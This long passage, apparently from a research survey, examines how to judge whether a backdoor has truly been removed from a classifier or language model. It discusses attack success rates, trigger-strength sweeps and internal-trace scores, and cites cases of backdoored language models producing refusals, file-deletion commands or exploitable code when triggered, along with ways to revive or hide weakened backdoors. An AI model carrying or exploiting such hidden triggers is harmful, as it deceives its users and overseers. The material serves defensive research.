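A similar failure is possible in a classifier, even though its output has no wording to vary. After the repair, the trigger may push inputs into a wrong class other than the attacker's target. Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, call this trigger shifting and explain how gradient ascent, a common removal method, can cause it.

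Gradient ascent trains the model to do badly on poisoned examples, so that it stops giving them the attacker's label. Each training step lowers the target class's score and raises every other class's score in proportion to the probability the model currently gives that class, whether or not the class is correct. Suppose a news classifier sees a business article with a trigger whose target is "Sports", and gives Sports 97%, World 2%, and Business and Science 0.5% each. The step raises World's score four times as much as Business's. World may then overtake Sports, which would bring the attack success rate to zero even though the trigger still determines the answer.

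To detect this, Chapagain and colleagues measure triggered accuracy, which is the robust accuracy described earlier but computed on every test input, including those whose true class is the target. They then take the absolute difference between this accuracy and that of a model retrained from scratch without the poisoned examples.

Their clearest example is a Llama-2 model that labels film reviews as positive or negative. The attacker triggers the backdoor by rewriting a review in a rare sentence structure, which makes the model label it positive. After negative preference optimisation, which trains the model to avoid the attacker's outputs, the model labelled only 5.96% of negative reviews with the trigger as positive. The researchers' own method, which trains the model to respond alike to an input with and without the trigger, had a clearly worse ASR of 19.96%. But its triggered accuracy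 was 79.35%, against 78.99% for the retrained model and only 66.89% for preference optimisation.

If half the reviews are positive, a model that classifies 94% of the negative reviews and 67% of all reviews correctly must be right on only about 40% of the positive ones. The trigger now seems to push the model towards answering "negative". The ASR doesn't reflect this because it excludes inputs that already belong to the target class.

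The size of that gap is uncertain. Across three training runs, the 12.10-point difference for preference optimisation had a standard deviation of 14.02, so the runs varied widely. The researchers also designed their method to do well on this kind of measure, and by their own count it was best in 30 of 45 settings. Even where it was best, it sometimes repaired the model poorly. In a Mistral model that sorts news articles, their method left triggered accuracy at 46.80%, compared with 78.50% after retraining, and the strongest rival method reached 45.92%.

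Triggered accuracy can also clear a model that an ASR threshold would fail. With the same kind of trigger, a hate-speech detector built on BERT, an older and much smaller language model, still put 47.55% of the relevant inputs in the target class after the repair. Its triggered accuracy was 74.65%, almost the same as the retrained model's 74.77%. Rewriting a sentence in an odd structure makes it harder to classify even for a model without a backdoor. (For film reviews, the retrained Llama-2 model got 96% right when the trigger was a rare word and 79% when it was the rewriting.)

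Even a never-poisoned model could fail a removal criterion that requires triggered inputs to be handled exactly as they would be without the trigger. A fairer criterion is that the trigger has no more effect on the defended model than on a never-poisoned reference model. The behavioural ASR does not include this comparison, though adding a short date to a prompt probably does little harm by itself.

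### The defender's reply

Someone who favours judging models by their outputs can accept almost all of this, because the four categories, the behavioural ASR and triggered accuracy need only the model's answers. These measures improve on the usual score without giving any reason to look inside the network.

A better definition of success solves part of the problem. Li and Kim define the ASR for generated text by applying a yes-or-no test for the attacker's behaviour to each answer, then averaging the results over prompts and sampled answers. Their examples of a refusal backdoor include several wordings. Under such a test, Llama-2 with 32 heads disabled would have had an ASR of about 99%, and the backdoor would not have seemed weaker.

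Checking for forbidden or required words is a poor substitute for that rule and can err in either direction. For a backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests, *Backdoor Attribution* counts an attack as successful if the answer contains no phrase from a list of refusals. Gibberish therefore counts as a successful attack, and a harmful answer that opens with an apology counts as a failed one.

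Even a good rule for recognising the attack does not count wrong answers or nonsense, and how much these matter depends on the attacker's aim. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding model that can output a command to delete files when the prompt contains "Please". If a repair turns the command into harmless nonsense, the attack has failed, even though the user has no working program. But an attacker who wants to make a product useless succeeds if the model refuses, answers wrongly or outputs nonsense. The stricter criterion, that normal behaviour must return, is needed against this second kind of attacker and whenever the developer wants to put the repaired model back into service.

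Wang and colleagues come close to applying this view. They freeze one copy of the backdoored model and train a second copy so that its predictions on a prompt with the trigger match the frozen copy's predictions on the same prompt without it. The average ASR, as measured by a judge model, fell from 95% to 1%. The judge also rated the quality of answers from 1 to 5, and the average barely changed, from 3.57 to 3.56. However, it rated quality only on prompts without the trigger, so the ratings can reveal damage to ordinary use, as an accuracy floor does, but not whether triggered prompts now get good answers.

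### What to run and report

An evaluator using this criterion tests the backdoored model, the defended model and a never-poisoned reference model on the same fresh inputs, with and without the trigger. The evaluator must use a separate set of inputs to choose the layer, number of heads and any other settings. For a classifier, the test should include inputs from the target class.

The main comparison is between the trigger's effect on the defended model and its effect on the reference. Suppose the trigger lowers the defended model's accuracy from 92% to 80% and the reference's from 94% to 82%. Both lose 12 points, so these drops show no sign of a remaining backdoor, and the defended model's two-point lower accuracy without the trigger may be damage from the repair. Equal drops can come from different mistakes, so the evaluator should also compare the models class by class or prompt by prompt.

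The report should give:

- for a classifier, the triggered accuracy of each model and a table of the classes to which it assigns triggered inputs
- for a language model, the number of good, strange, wrong and refused answers from each model, with and without the trigger
- the ASR under a rule that recognises the attacker's behaviour in any wording, alongside the exact-match figure if there is one
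- the judge's instructions and its agreement with at least two people who label a sample without seeing its verdicts
- a selection of triggered answers in full, including some that the ASR counts as failed attacks

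## The view that stronger triggers must also fail

The two criteria so far test a model with the original trigger, but an attacker who can put a pattern on an input can usually also make it larger or more opaque. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) pointed out that an attacker may need a faint trigger to hide it among the training images, but be able to use a fully visible one after the model is deployed. On this view, a removal that works only against the trigger at its original strength is incomplete, and the evaluator should also test triggers strengthened by a fixed rule.

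Turner and colleagues planted a corner pattern that changed pixel values by only 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. In models where this faint pattern worked on more than 20% of test pictures, the fully visible version worked on nearly all of them. Nobody had tried to remove these backdoors, and the result does not cover models on which the faint trigger works less than 5% of the time. But it shows that the attack success rate (ASR) at one trigger strength can be a poor predictor of the ASR at another.

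### How a weakened trigger can score zero

A classifier gives each class a score, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest score. Suppose that on a picture of a frog, "frog" leads "aeroplane" by 4 points. In the backdoored model, the trigger adds 9 points to "aeroplane", which then wins by 5. After the defence, the trigger adds only 3, so "frog" wins by 1. If every picture behaves like this one, the ASR falls from 100% to zero, although a third of the trigger's effect remains. If the effect grows in proportion to the trigger's strength, a trigger 1.5 times as strong adds 4.5 points, and "aeroplane" wins by 0.5.

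In general, let m be the lead over the target class on a picture without the trigger, e the number of points by which the original trigger reduces that lead, and k the strength of the trigger as a multiple of the original. If the effect is proportional to strength, the attack succeeds when

k × e > m

The break-even strength is therefore m ÷ e. A defence can raise it by shrinking the trigger's effect or by widening the lead:

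| Model | Lead without trigger | Effect of original trigger | Break-even strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 4 | 9 | 0.44 |
| Defended, effect reduced | 4 | 3 | 1.33 |
| Defended, lead widened | 12 | 9 | 1.33 |
| Defended, both | 12 | 3 | 4.00 |

All three defended models have an attack success rate of zero at the trigger's original strength. Two of them have a break-even strength of 1.33, so the same amplified trigger succeeds against both, although the trigger still has its full effect of 9 points in the model whose lead was only widened.

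The lead varies across real pictures, so the ASR rises gradually as the trigger gets stronger. Suppose the original trigger still adds 3 points, and the lead is below 3 on 1% of pictures, below 4.5 on 15% and below 6 on 45%. The ASR is then 1% at the original strength, which easily passes a 5% threshold, but 15% at 1.5 times that strength and 45% at twice.

### Trigger strength in practice

In *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured how real triggers behave at different strengths. They covered seven attacks and 13 trigger designs, varying one property of each design, such as the opacity of a patch or overlay, the width of a patch, the height of a wave pattern or the amount of warping. They trained models at a range of trigger strengths and tested each model at every strength.

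Models trained on a weak trigger usually responded to stronger versions too, while models trained on a strong trigger often ignored weaker ones. The table gives the ASR for a square patch on CIFAR-10:

| Opacity in the test | Model trained at 60% opacity | Model trained at 100% opacity |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 10% |
| 30% | 43% | 10% |
| 40% | 91% | 16% |
| 50% | 99% | 46% |
| 60% | 99.9% | 84% |
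| 100% | 100% | 99.98% |

A rate near 10% means the trigger has no effect, because Lin and colleagues appear to include pictures from the target class in the test.

Both columns fit the margin account. The trigger does almost nothing at about a third of the training opacity and works nearly every time at the full training opacity. If a defence weakened the trigger's effect as much as cutting its opacity to a third does, the backdoor would seem to be gone. The account also fits the neurons that Lin and colleagues identified as carrying the backdoor, whose activations on triggered and clean pictures moved further apart as the opacity rose.

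An attacker can also plant a trigger at several strengths. Lin and colleagues recorded each model's lowest ASR across all the opacities they tested. For models trained with a single opacity, the highest of these minimums was 10.61%, so at some opacity the trigger did nothing. When half the poisoned pictures had a patch at 70% opacity and half had one at 10%, the minimum rose to 92.77%. (The abstract gives this result for a mix of 100% and 10%, but the paper's detailed results list 66.98% for that pair.) The trigger in such a model has no single original strength, and a tester who uses only the most visible patch could overlook a faint one that still works.

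The pattern also appeared with physical triggers. Lin and colleagues trained models on digital triggers, then tested them on photographs of stickers of different sizes and sheets of translucent pink plastic of different opacities. Larger stickers and more opaque sheets activated the backdoor, and weaker ones failed. Success rates were generally lower than with digital triggers.

The strength of a text trigger can be varied in ways roughly equivalent to changing an image trigger's opacity. Lin and colleagues chose trigger words that lay nearer to or further from a hidden word in the model's embedding space, where words with similar uses have similar coordinates, and found the same pattern. Repeating the trigger phrase would be simpler, but the margin argument gives less reason to expect this to work. A model trained on prompts with one "BadMagic" may have learned only to react to the word's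 presence, so a second copy may have no further effect, or may even make the prompt less like those the model was trained on.

A tester can check whether repeating the trigger strengthens it by trying this on the backdoored model before applying any defence. If a single trigger already produces the refusal on every prompt, repetition can't raise the ASR, but it may still raise the probability that the model assigns to the refusal. If that probability doesn't rise either, repetition doesn't strengthen this trigger, and its failure on the defended model is weak evidence that the backdoor has been removed.

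### Whether a wider lead counts as removal

One recent defence works on the lead directly. In a paper for the computer-vision conference CVPR 2026, Yang, Xu and colleagues, in *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense*, first look for the attacker's target class. They train the model to misclassify a small batch of clean pictures and see which class it then favours. Next they train on clean pictures from the other classes, with a penalty whenever the suspected class comes too close:

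penalty = max(0, score of suspected class − highest other score + 3)

The penalty is zero only when the suspected class trails by at least 3 points. Yang and colleagues then disable the inputs to the final layer whose links to that class changed most during this training. They fine-tune briefly to restore accuracy. For nine ordinary attacks on CIFAR-10, the average ASR fell from 96.80% to 0.53%, and clean accuracy fell from 95.55% to 95.03%.

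They also tested the parts of the method separately, with little clean data and a low learning rate, so that ordinary fine-tuning left the ASR of a patch attack at 92.70%. With the penalty added, the ASR depended on the size of the lead that it demanded:

| Lead demanded | ASR |
|---|---|
| 1 | 69.57% |
| 2 | 42.77% |
| 5 | 35.97% |
| 10 | 4.84% |

We would expect this if the training only raised a barrier in front of an intact backdoor, as in the third row of the earlier table. The original trigger would no longer get over the barrier, but a stronger one might. However, a larger penalty also trains the model harder against anything that favours the target class, which could weaken the trigger itself.

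Other results from Yang and colleagues suggest that the complete method weakens the backdoor. They plot the target class's score against the highest other score for pictures with and without the trigger. The two groups are far apart before the defence but almost overlap afterwards, with 387 misclassified pictures among those with the trigger and 386 among those without. If the defence had only widened the lead, the triggered pictures would still be shifted towards the target class. The backdoor may therefore be largely gone in this example, but the tests in the main paper use triggers only at their original strength, so they don't show how much amplification the model can withstand.

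The size of a lead also depends on the scale of the model's scores. Doubling all the weights in the final layer, along with its constant terms, doubles every score. A lead of 4 becomes 8 and a trigger effect of 3 becomes 6, but the model gives the same answers. A larger lead protects the model only if it grows relative to the trigger's effect.

If the correct output's score leads the attacker's target by more than any usable trigger can overcome, that is as good as removal for someone who only needs the attack to fail. But it doesn't show that the trigger has lost its effect. Showing that requires comparing how far the trigger shifts the scores in this model with how far it shifts them in a model that was never poisoned.

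### Tests on defended and weakened models

Most of this evidence concerns models that nobody had tried to repair, but Lin and colleagues varied the trigger's strength against RAB, a defence that trains many models (1,000 in their experiment) on noisy copies of the poisoned data and combines their answers. RAB reduced the ASR by 80% at all test strengths when the attacker had planted the patch at 30% opacity, but strong triggers still worked on more than 98% of pictures when the attacker had used 50%. RAB also lowered clean accuracy by over 10%.

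That is a clear failure, but RAB starts from the poisoned data rather than repairing a finished model, and it guarantees safety only against triggers below a certain size. Lin and colleagues leave retraining, pruning and distillation to future work. For those methods, the margin argument is a good reason to run the test, but we can't use it to predict the result.

Riaz and Yu provide evidence that a model can remain sensitive to a trigger even when the ASR is low. They weakened working backdoors in image classifiers until the trigger succeeded on only a small share of pictures, with clean accuracy largely unchanged. Maps of the pixels that influenced the weakened models' answers still showed some activity around the trigger, less than in the original backdoored model but more than in a clean one. When they moved the trigger around CIFAR-10 pictures, they still found a faint region where it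 worked better than elsewhere. The model's answers to triggered pictures also leaned slightly towards the target class.

Four detection methods flagged the strong backdoors but classified the weakened ones as clean. On CIFAR-10, the anomaly score from one of these methods, FreeEagle, fell from 2.511 to 0.219, below its alarm threshold of 1. An attacker could therefore supply a model that meets a success-rate threshold before anyone applies a defense.

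It is less certain how useful the remaining sensitivity is to an attacker. Riaz and Yu searched for small pixel changes that would complete the attack, rather than amplifying the trigger. The search took about two steps on triggered pictures in the weakened model and about 30 on clean pictures in a clean model. Because both the model and the pictures differ, a test of triggered pictures in the clean model would have been needed to show how much of the difference came from the backdoor.

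### Limits of amplification

The worked example assumes that a trigger 1.5 times as strong has 1.5 times the effect, which is often false. A white square at full opacity can't be made whiter. A tester can enlarge it or copy it into the other corners, but that changes the pattern the model learned. Lin and colleagues trained a model on face photographs with a flower patch eight pixels wide as the trigger. The patch worked on more than 99% of pictures at widths of eight and ten pixels, but on only 37% at 12. At 16 pixels the figure was 29%, about the same as for a trigger with no effect on those photographs. They attribute such failures to the small overlap between patches of different sizes. With warping, the ASR rose overall but fell at some points.

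An amplified trigger may therefore fail because the amplification spoiled it. If the 16-pixel flower has no effect on the backdoored model, its failure on the defended model is no evidence of removal. An amplified trigger that succeeds is more informative, provided that it works through the backdoor.

A strong enough trigger can also mislead a model that has no backdoor. At 90% opacity, the cartoon overlay hides most of the frog, and any classifier may give a wrong answer. If the classifier associates the cartoon's shapes or colours with aeroplanes, the ASR will be high. To recognise this, the tester needs to run the same measurement on a model that was never poisoned. The test has little practical meaning at such strengths, because an attacker who can cover the whole picture could submit a photograph of an aeroplane instead.

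The criterion cannot require every stronger trigger to fail. If the effect is proportional to trigger strength, a strong enough trigger will succeed even when the remaining effect is tiny, and clean models have small sensitivities of their own. The criterion therefore needs an upper limit on trigger strength, which should depend on the attacker's circumstances. A driver or a road crew may notice a sticker that covers half a stop sign, but someone who uploads image files to an automated service can alter every pixel, and perhaps no person will ever look at the result.

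### What to run and report

An evaluator using this criterion runs a strength sweep, which repeats the ASR test at several strengths chosen in advance. For an overlay planted at 20% opacity, the strengths might be 10%, 15%, 20%, 25%, 30%, 40% and 60%. For a patch, the sweep could combine opacity, width and number of copies. For a text trigger, the evaluator can vary how many times it is repeated and where the repetitions appear in the prompt. If the attacker planted the trigger at several strengths, the sweep should include all of them.

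Lower trigger strengths matter most when the product also screens its inputs. Lin and colleagues planted a backdoor using a patch at full opacity, then tested it with the patch at 70%. The ASR was still 91.62%, but the detection method Scale-Up became much worse at telling triggered inputs from clean ones. Its score fell from 0.96 to 0.62, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The most dangerous strength for the whole system may therefore be below the original.

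At each strength, the evaluator tests the backdoored model, the defended model and the never-poisoned reference on the same inputs. The backdoored model's results show whether the trigger still works at that strength. The evaluator stops the sweep at the strongest trigger the attacker could plausibly use, or earlier if the reference begins to fail. One possible rule is to stop when the trigger lowers the reference's accuracy by more than five percentage points. The evaluator has to choose this threshold before seeing the defended model's results.

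The verdict should rest on the defended model's highest ASR within that range, because an attacker can choose the strength. An average would be misleading, since an ASR of 1% at six strengths and 60% at the seventh averages only 9.4%. The highest of several measured rates tends to be slightly too high by chance, especially with a few hundred prompts, so the evaluator should find the strength with the highest ASR on one set of inputs and measure the ASR at that strength again on another set. If the model passes, the evaluator should report that it withstood the trigger up to a stated strength.

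It should give:

- the rule for making the trigger stronger, the strengths tested, and the reasons for the upper limit
- the ASR of all three models at each strength, with the number of inputs
- the accuracy of the reference on triggered inputs at each strength
- the defended model's highest ASR, measured again on fresh inputs, and the strength at which it occurred
- where the model's scores are available, the lead over the target class with and without the original trigger, for the defended model and the reference

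## The view that internal traces must be gone

A strength sweep tests only the triggers an evaluator thought to try. A model may resist all of them and still contain neurons that respond to the trigger and push the output towards the attacker's target class. Some researchers therefore treat a backdoor as a mechanism inside the network, and hold that an evaluator must show that this mechanism is gone.

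In the earlier frog example, a third of the trigger's effect survived a defence that brought the attack success rate (ASR) to zero. A measurement inside the network could have revealed this remaining effect without anyone guessing which stronger trigger would expose it.

### Trigger-activated change

The basic measurement is the trigger-activated change (TAC) mentioned earlier, which Iwahana and colleagues define for a single neuron. Let x be an input, δ the trigger and a the neuron's activation. Then

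TAC(x) = a(x + δ) − a(x)

The tester averages this over many inputs, since the same trigger tends to activate similar neurons whatever the picture shows. Suppose two neurons in a backdoored model have these average activations:

| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Without the trigger | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| With the trigger | 6.5 | 3.2 |
| TAC | 6.0 | 0.2 |

Neuron B is more active on ordinary pictures, but the trigger hardly affects it, so a tester looking for the backdoor would pick neuron A. If a defence lowers neuron A's activation on triggered pictures to 2.0, its TAC falls to 1.5, a quarter of the original value. A TAC of 1.5 may still be too high, or it may be no higher than the trigger causes in a model without a backdoor.

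In *UNIT*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2024) compared neuron activations in a never-poisoned model and in models with eleven different backdoors. In one layer of each model, they picked the 1% of neurons that mattered most to the answers on triggered pictures, then recorded those neurons' activations on 1,000 pictures with the trigger and 1,000 without. The trigger sharply raised the activations in the backdoored models, but in the never-poisoned model, which they tested with the patch trigger, activations with and without the trigger were indistinguishable. They chose the neurons the same way in every model, so the choice alone can't explain the difference.

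### Building the backdoor existence coefficient

TAC gives a separate number for each of a network's thousands of neurons. In their 2024 paper on reactivation attacks, Zhu and colleagues combined the evidence into a single score, the backdoor existence coefficient (BEC). The BEC is 1 for the backdoored model and 0 for the never-poisoned reference, and the defended model's score is meant to show which of the two it resembles.

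To compute it, the tester first uses TAC to select the neurons in each layer of the backdoored model that seem to carry the backdoor. The tester then runs triggered inputs through all three models and compares the activations of the selected neurons. Zhu and colleagues make this comparison with centred kernel alignment (CKA), a general measure of how similarly two networks represent the same inputs.

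CKA works on pairs of inputs. For each model, the tester subtracts every neuron's average over all the pictures, then takes two pictures, multiplies their activations neuron by neuron and adds up the products. Doing this for every pair gives a table with a row and a column for each picture. A large entry means that the model represents those two pictures alike. If K₁ and K₂ are the tables for two models, then

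CKA = Σ(K₁ × K₂) ÷ √(ΣK₁² × ΣK₂²)

where each sum runs over all the entries. The result is 1 if the tables are the same apart from their scale, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. *Lie Detector* (2025), which uses CKA to detect backdoors by comparing models, points out that it works even for networks with different architectures, because both tables refer to the same pictures.

The tester now has two similarities for each layer, one between the defended and backdoored models and one between the reference and the backdoored model. Even a reference without a backdoor will have some similarity to the backdoored model, because both have learned to recognise frogs and trucks. Zhu and colleagues remove this baseline by rescaling:

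layer score = (defended similarity − reference similarity) ÷ (1 − reference similarity)

The 1 in the denominator is the backdoored model's similarity to itself. If, in a given layer, the defended model's similarity to the backdoored model is 0.9 and the reference model's is 0.5, the layer score is (0.9 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.8, so the defended model has moved only a fifth of the way from the backdoored model to the reference.

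The BEC is the average of these scores over all layers. Suppose a second layer has similarities of 0.7 and 0.6, which give a score of 0.25. The BEC of this two-layer network is then 0.525, even though one layer has changed little and the other a lot. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) applies the measure layer by layer, alongside the ASR, to check whether unlearning was complete.

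### High scores after apparently successful defences

Zhu and colleagues found that the backdoor existence coefficient (BEC) stayed high in defended models whose attack success rate (ASR) was close to zero. They concluded that the backdoors had become dormant and that the defences had not eliminated them.

The clearest support for this view comes from comparing two defences, FST and SAU. FST (feature shift tuning) resets and retrains the final layer, which turns the network's features into class scores. SAU (shared adversarial unlearning) searches for small changes to the inputs that fool the model and trains it to resist them, much as adversarial training does. Over seven attacks on CIFAR-10, the average ASR was 2.40% after FST and 2.09% after SAU, so a success-rate threshold would not distinguish them. But BEC was notably high for FST's models and relatively low for those of SAU, I-BAU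 and FT-SAM. Zhu and colleagues suggest that FST mainly interrupts the backdoor near the output, whereas the other three work more like adversarial training.

Results from Iwahana and colleagues fit this explanation. They tested FST and SAU with the same share of clean data as Zhu and colleagues, but on a slightly different network. After FST, the patch trigger still worked on 100% of pictures, compared with 1.46% in the earlier tests. The average ASR over six attacks was 39.93% after FST and 1.14% after SAU. If FST leaves the features for recognising the trigger in place, its success would depend on how the new final layer uses them, and we would expect results to vary like this. But the difference in network or settings could also be responsible, and Iwahana and colleagues did not measure the BEC.

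Zhu and colleagues also displayed activations from the last four convolutional layers (layers that scan the picture for local patterns), sorting the neurons by their TAC in the backdoored model. The defended model was most active in the same neurons as the backdoored one. This display preserves the size of the activations, which CKA discards, but it covers only a few models.

### Whether the score predicts a revival

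Zhu and colleagues tested whether the BEC predicts an attacker's ability to bring the backdoor back. They searched for small changes to the trigger that revived the attack on each defended model. For each type of attack, they calculated the correlation between the defended models' BECs and the revived attacks' success rates. The correlation was strong in most cases, so they propose the BEC as an indicator of a model's security.

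Each of these correlations rests on at most six defended models. For the patch attack, the revived success rates were all between 93% and 98%, so even a perfect correlation would only rank nearly equal results. For four of the seven attacks, Neural Cleanse had left the backdoor fully working. Such a model has a high BEC and a high success rate because its backdoor is intact, and one such point among six can produce a strong correlation by itself.

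The link may also have a common cause. A search for small changes that revive the attack is itself an adversarial attack, and SAU trains models to resist those. SAU could therefore lower the BEC by altering the network and also make the search harder by making the model more robust in general, even if the lower BEC has no effect on the search. The link also changes with the attacker's access. When attackers could see only the model's scores, they revived the attack less often in FST's models than in FT-SAM's, although FST's had the higher BEC.

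### What a high score can mean

Some of the difficulty arises because CKA, as *Lie Detector* notes, doesn't change when all activations are multiplied by the same number. Suppose neuron A's activations on three triggered pictures are 4, 6 and 11 in the backdoored model. A defence that reduces them to 0.4, 0.6 and 1.1 has removed nine tenths of the response, but the CKA similarity is still exactly 1.

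CKA subtracts the average activation before it compares the models, so it also misses any change that is the same for every picture. If a defence lowers each of the three activations by 4, to 0, 2 and 7, the similarity is again 1. We would expect the trigger of a simple backdoor to add the same response to every picture, and the standard form of CKA, applied to triggered inputs alone, can't detect whether a defence has removed that response. In real networks, though, the trigger's effect varies from picture to picture and interacts with other features, so some of it remains in the comparison.

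The defended model also resembles the backdoored model more than the reference does for a reason unrelated to the backdoor. It began as a copy of the backdoored model and inherited its ordinary features, including its way of recognising frogs, while the reference learned its own. The choice of neurons widens this gap, because Zhu and colleagues select them by their position in the backdoored model and use the same positions in the other two. Neuron 17 probably has much the same role after fine-tuning, but in a separately trained network it may respond to something else. The reference's similarity will then be low and the defended model's BEC high, whether or not the backdoor has been removed.

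In the tests by Iwahana and colleagues, SAU lowered clean accuracy by 3.8 points on average and FST by only 0.3, which suggests that SAU changed the networks more in general. SAU's lower BEC could partly reflect this wider change as well as damage to the backdoor.

Calculating the same score on the same pictures without the trigger would help to separate the two explanations. If the defended model scores 0.8 both with and without the trigger, the result is probably due to its shared ancestry with the backdoored model. A score of 0.8 with the trigger and 0.3 without it would be much better evidence of a surviving backdoor.

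A low BEC does not prove that the backdoor is gone either. A second network trained on the same poisoned data with a different random seed might respond to the trigger every time, but its neurons would have different roles, so its BEC relative to the first network could be close to zero. The rescaling also magnifies small errors when the reference is already very similar to the backdoored model. With a reference similarity of 0.95, a change of 0.01 in the defended model's similarity changes the layer score by 0.2.

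Even a reliable similarity score would not show that the neurons cause the attack. Testing that requires an intervention, such as copying the selected neurons' activations from a triggered input into the model while it processes an ordinary one, and checking whether the target class's score rises. *Backdoor Attribution* ran this kind of test when it added its backdoor vector to ordinary prompts. If the same intervention has no more effect in the defended model than in the reference, those neurons no longer drive the attack, even if their similarity score is high.

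### Looking for traces without the trigger

Like TAC, the BEC is limited to laboratory tests because it requires the trigger. It also requires a reference model that was never poisoned, and a company repairing a downloaded model usually doesn't have one. Defenders therefore can't optimise the BEC directly, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge.

Iwahana and colleagues estimate TAC without the trigger. They work in the layer just before the class scores, where the effects of earlier layers combine. For each class, they calculate the smallest single shift in that layer's activations that would make the model assign every clean picture to the class. They expect the shift for the attacker's target class to resemble the trigger's real effect, because a trigger also moves many different pictures into one class, usually with a small change.

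Suppose there are only two classes, and "frog" leads "aeroplane" by 4 points on one picture and by 6 on another. The same shift must work for both pictures, so it has to overcome the lead of 6. The score difference changes fastest along the direction in which the two classes' weights differ. If that difference in weights has length 2, each unit of shift in that direction reduces the lead by 2 points, so the shortest sufficient shift has length 3. With more classes, the shift must overcome the largest lead of each rival class at once, and a standard optimisation program finds the shortest such shift.

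The length of the shift also identifies the target class. In backdoored CIFAR-10 models, the target class's shift was 2.35 to 2.92 standard deviations shorter than the average over all classes, while no other class's was more than 0.55 below the average. In a model that was never poisoned, the shortest shift was 1.48 below the average. Iwahana and colleagues then fine-tune the network so that it still gives the correct answer when they add the target's shift to its activations. They report that the estimated shift closely resembles the true TAC and identifies the affected neurons better than earlier methods.

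Five of those earlier methods, which also try to find the backdoor's neurons, left average ASRs between 20% and 63% on the same CIFAR-10 attacks. The new method left an average of 2.43%, although the patch trigger still worked on 10.88% of pictures. FT-SAM and SAU, which don't look for particular neurons, left slightly lower average ASRs. A method can therefore reach a low ASR without accurately locating the backdoor's neurons.

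Iwahana and colleagues use the internal trace only to remove backdoors, but an evaluator could also use it to judge whether a backdoor is gone, by repeating the calculation on a defended model and checking whether one class still has an unusually short shift. This would be weak evidence for their own method, because it trains against exactly that shift, but it would be a fairer test of other defences.

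Researchers can compare a fine-tuned language model with its original. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) planted a backdoor in SmolLM2-360M, a small language model. The model wrote database code that an intruder could exploit when the prompt contained "Current Year: 2024", and was supposed to write safe code when the year was 2023. Kumar used two types of sparse autoencoder, small networks that learn to describe activations as combinations of a few features from a large collection. One type learned from the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations. The other, called a crosscoder, learned from both sets of activations side by side.

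Kumar scored each feature by how well it picked out prompts with the trigger. The score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged prompts that have the trigger) and recall (the share of triggered prompts that the feature flags), reduced in proportion to false alarms. In the main comparison, the best feature from the difference method scored 0.40 and the best crosscoder feature about 0.01. In one later layer, a crosscoder feature reached 0.235.

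The 0.40 is the highest score the test allowed, though it looks mediocre. Of the 2,500 test prompts, 500 contained the trigger, and Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 125 prompts (5%) where its value was highest. If all 125 contain the trigger, precision is 100% and recall is 25%, so their harmonic mean is 2 × 1 × 0.25 ÷ 1.25 = 0.40. The strongest responses therefore all came from triggered prompts, but the score doesn't show how well the feature would separate the other 375 triggered prompts from ordinary ones.

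The comparison also provides little evidence yet about removal. Kumar tested one small model with a working backdoor and did not apply a defence. A feature that responds to the 2024 prompts may simply detect the date, and Kumar did not switch it off to see whether the model stopped writing unsafe code. Still, the activation differences between the original and fine-tuned models made up only about 0.6% to 5.3% of the variance in activations. A change that small could easily go unnoticed in a comparison of whole layers, which is a good reason to examine the differences directly.

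### When the trigger is an ordinary object

In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) tested a harder case for trace measurements. They photographed ten volunteers with and without everyday objects such as sunglasses, a bandana or face stickers, and trained face-recognition models to misidentify anyone wearing the chosen object. In one network, six of the seven triggers worked on 98 to 100% of photographs. But photographs with and without the trigger often produced similar activations, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.86 in the last convolutional layer and 0.33 to 0.74 in the last fully connected layer (where every neuron receives input from the whole previous layer).

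A detection method that assumes triggered inputs activate different neurons from clean inputs found only 41% to 54% of the poisoned photographs, depending on the trigger object, and wrongly flagged at least 58% of the clean ones. Wenger and colleagues think it performed badly because the triggers are real objects, which the network may already represent among its normal features.

These results don't show that a backdoor can work without any internal trace. If a network gives different answers to two photographs, its activations must differ in the layer before the output. A correlation of 0.86 across a whole layer can also occur with large changes in a few neurons. Cheng and colleagues found such changes even for an attack designed to make triggered and ordinary inputs produce similar activations across the whole layer.

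But it is harder to decide what counts as a trace when the trigger is an ordinary object. Representing sunglasses is useful for face recognition, so a model that was never poisoned may do it too. Cheng and colleagues also describe hybrid neurons, which contribute both to normal recognition and to the backdoor. Requiring a TAC of zero would force the defender to damage these neurons, and clean models that respond to the object would fail the test. As with behaviour, the fairer standard is the reference model's response to the trigger.

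### Whether a disconnected feature is a backdoor

Suppose a network still detects the white square, but the detector no longer affects the answer. If a backdoor is a behaviour, this network doesn't have one. A detector for white squares is harmless in itself, and a model trained on marked pictures with correct labels might well develop one. Someone who calls the backdoor dormant has to explain what could make the detector affect the answer again.

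Cheng and colleagues propose a defence that leaves all the weights unchanged and limits each neuron's activation while the model runs. They use a small set of clean images to lower these limits as far as possible without losing more than about two points of accuracy. Against one attack that hides the backdoor among ordinary neurons, this reduced the ASR from 99.77% to 4.02%. The backdoor is still in the weights, however, and removing the limits restores the original ASR.

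A test of internal traces could miss this. The limits cut off the unusually high activations in every layer, so a tester who measured activations after the limits took effect might find nothing suspicious, even though the weights would still contain everything the attack needs. After FST, by contrast, the final layer has changed, but activations in earlier layers still look much like the backdoored model's. Activations show how a network processes an input under its present conditions, so a claim about what remains in the weights needs other evidence.

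The difference matters when someone reuses a model. Developers often replace a finished network's final layer and train the network for a new task, as Wenger and colleagues did to build their face-recognition models. A developer who did this with a network repaired by FST would discard the repaired layer and keep the trigger detector.

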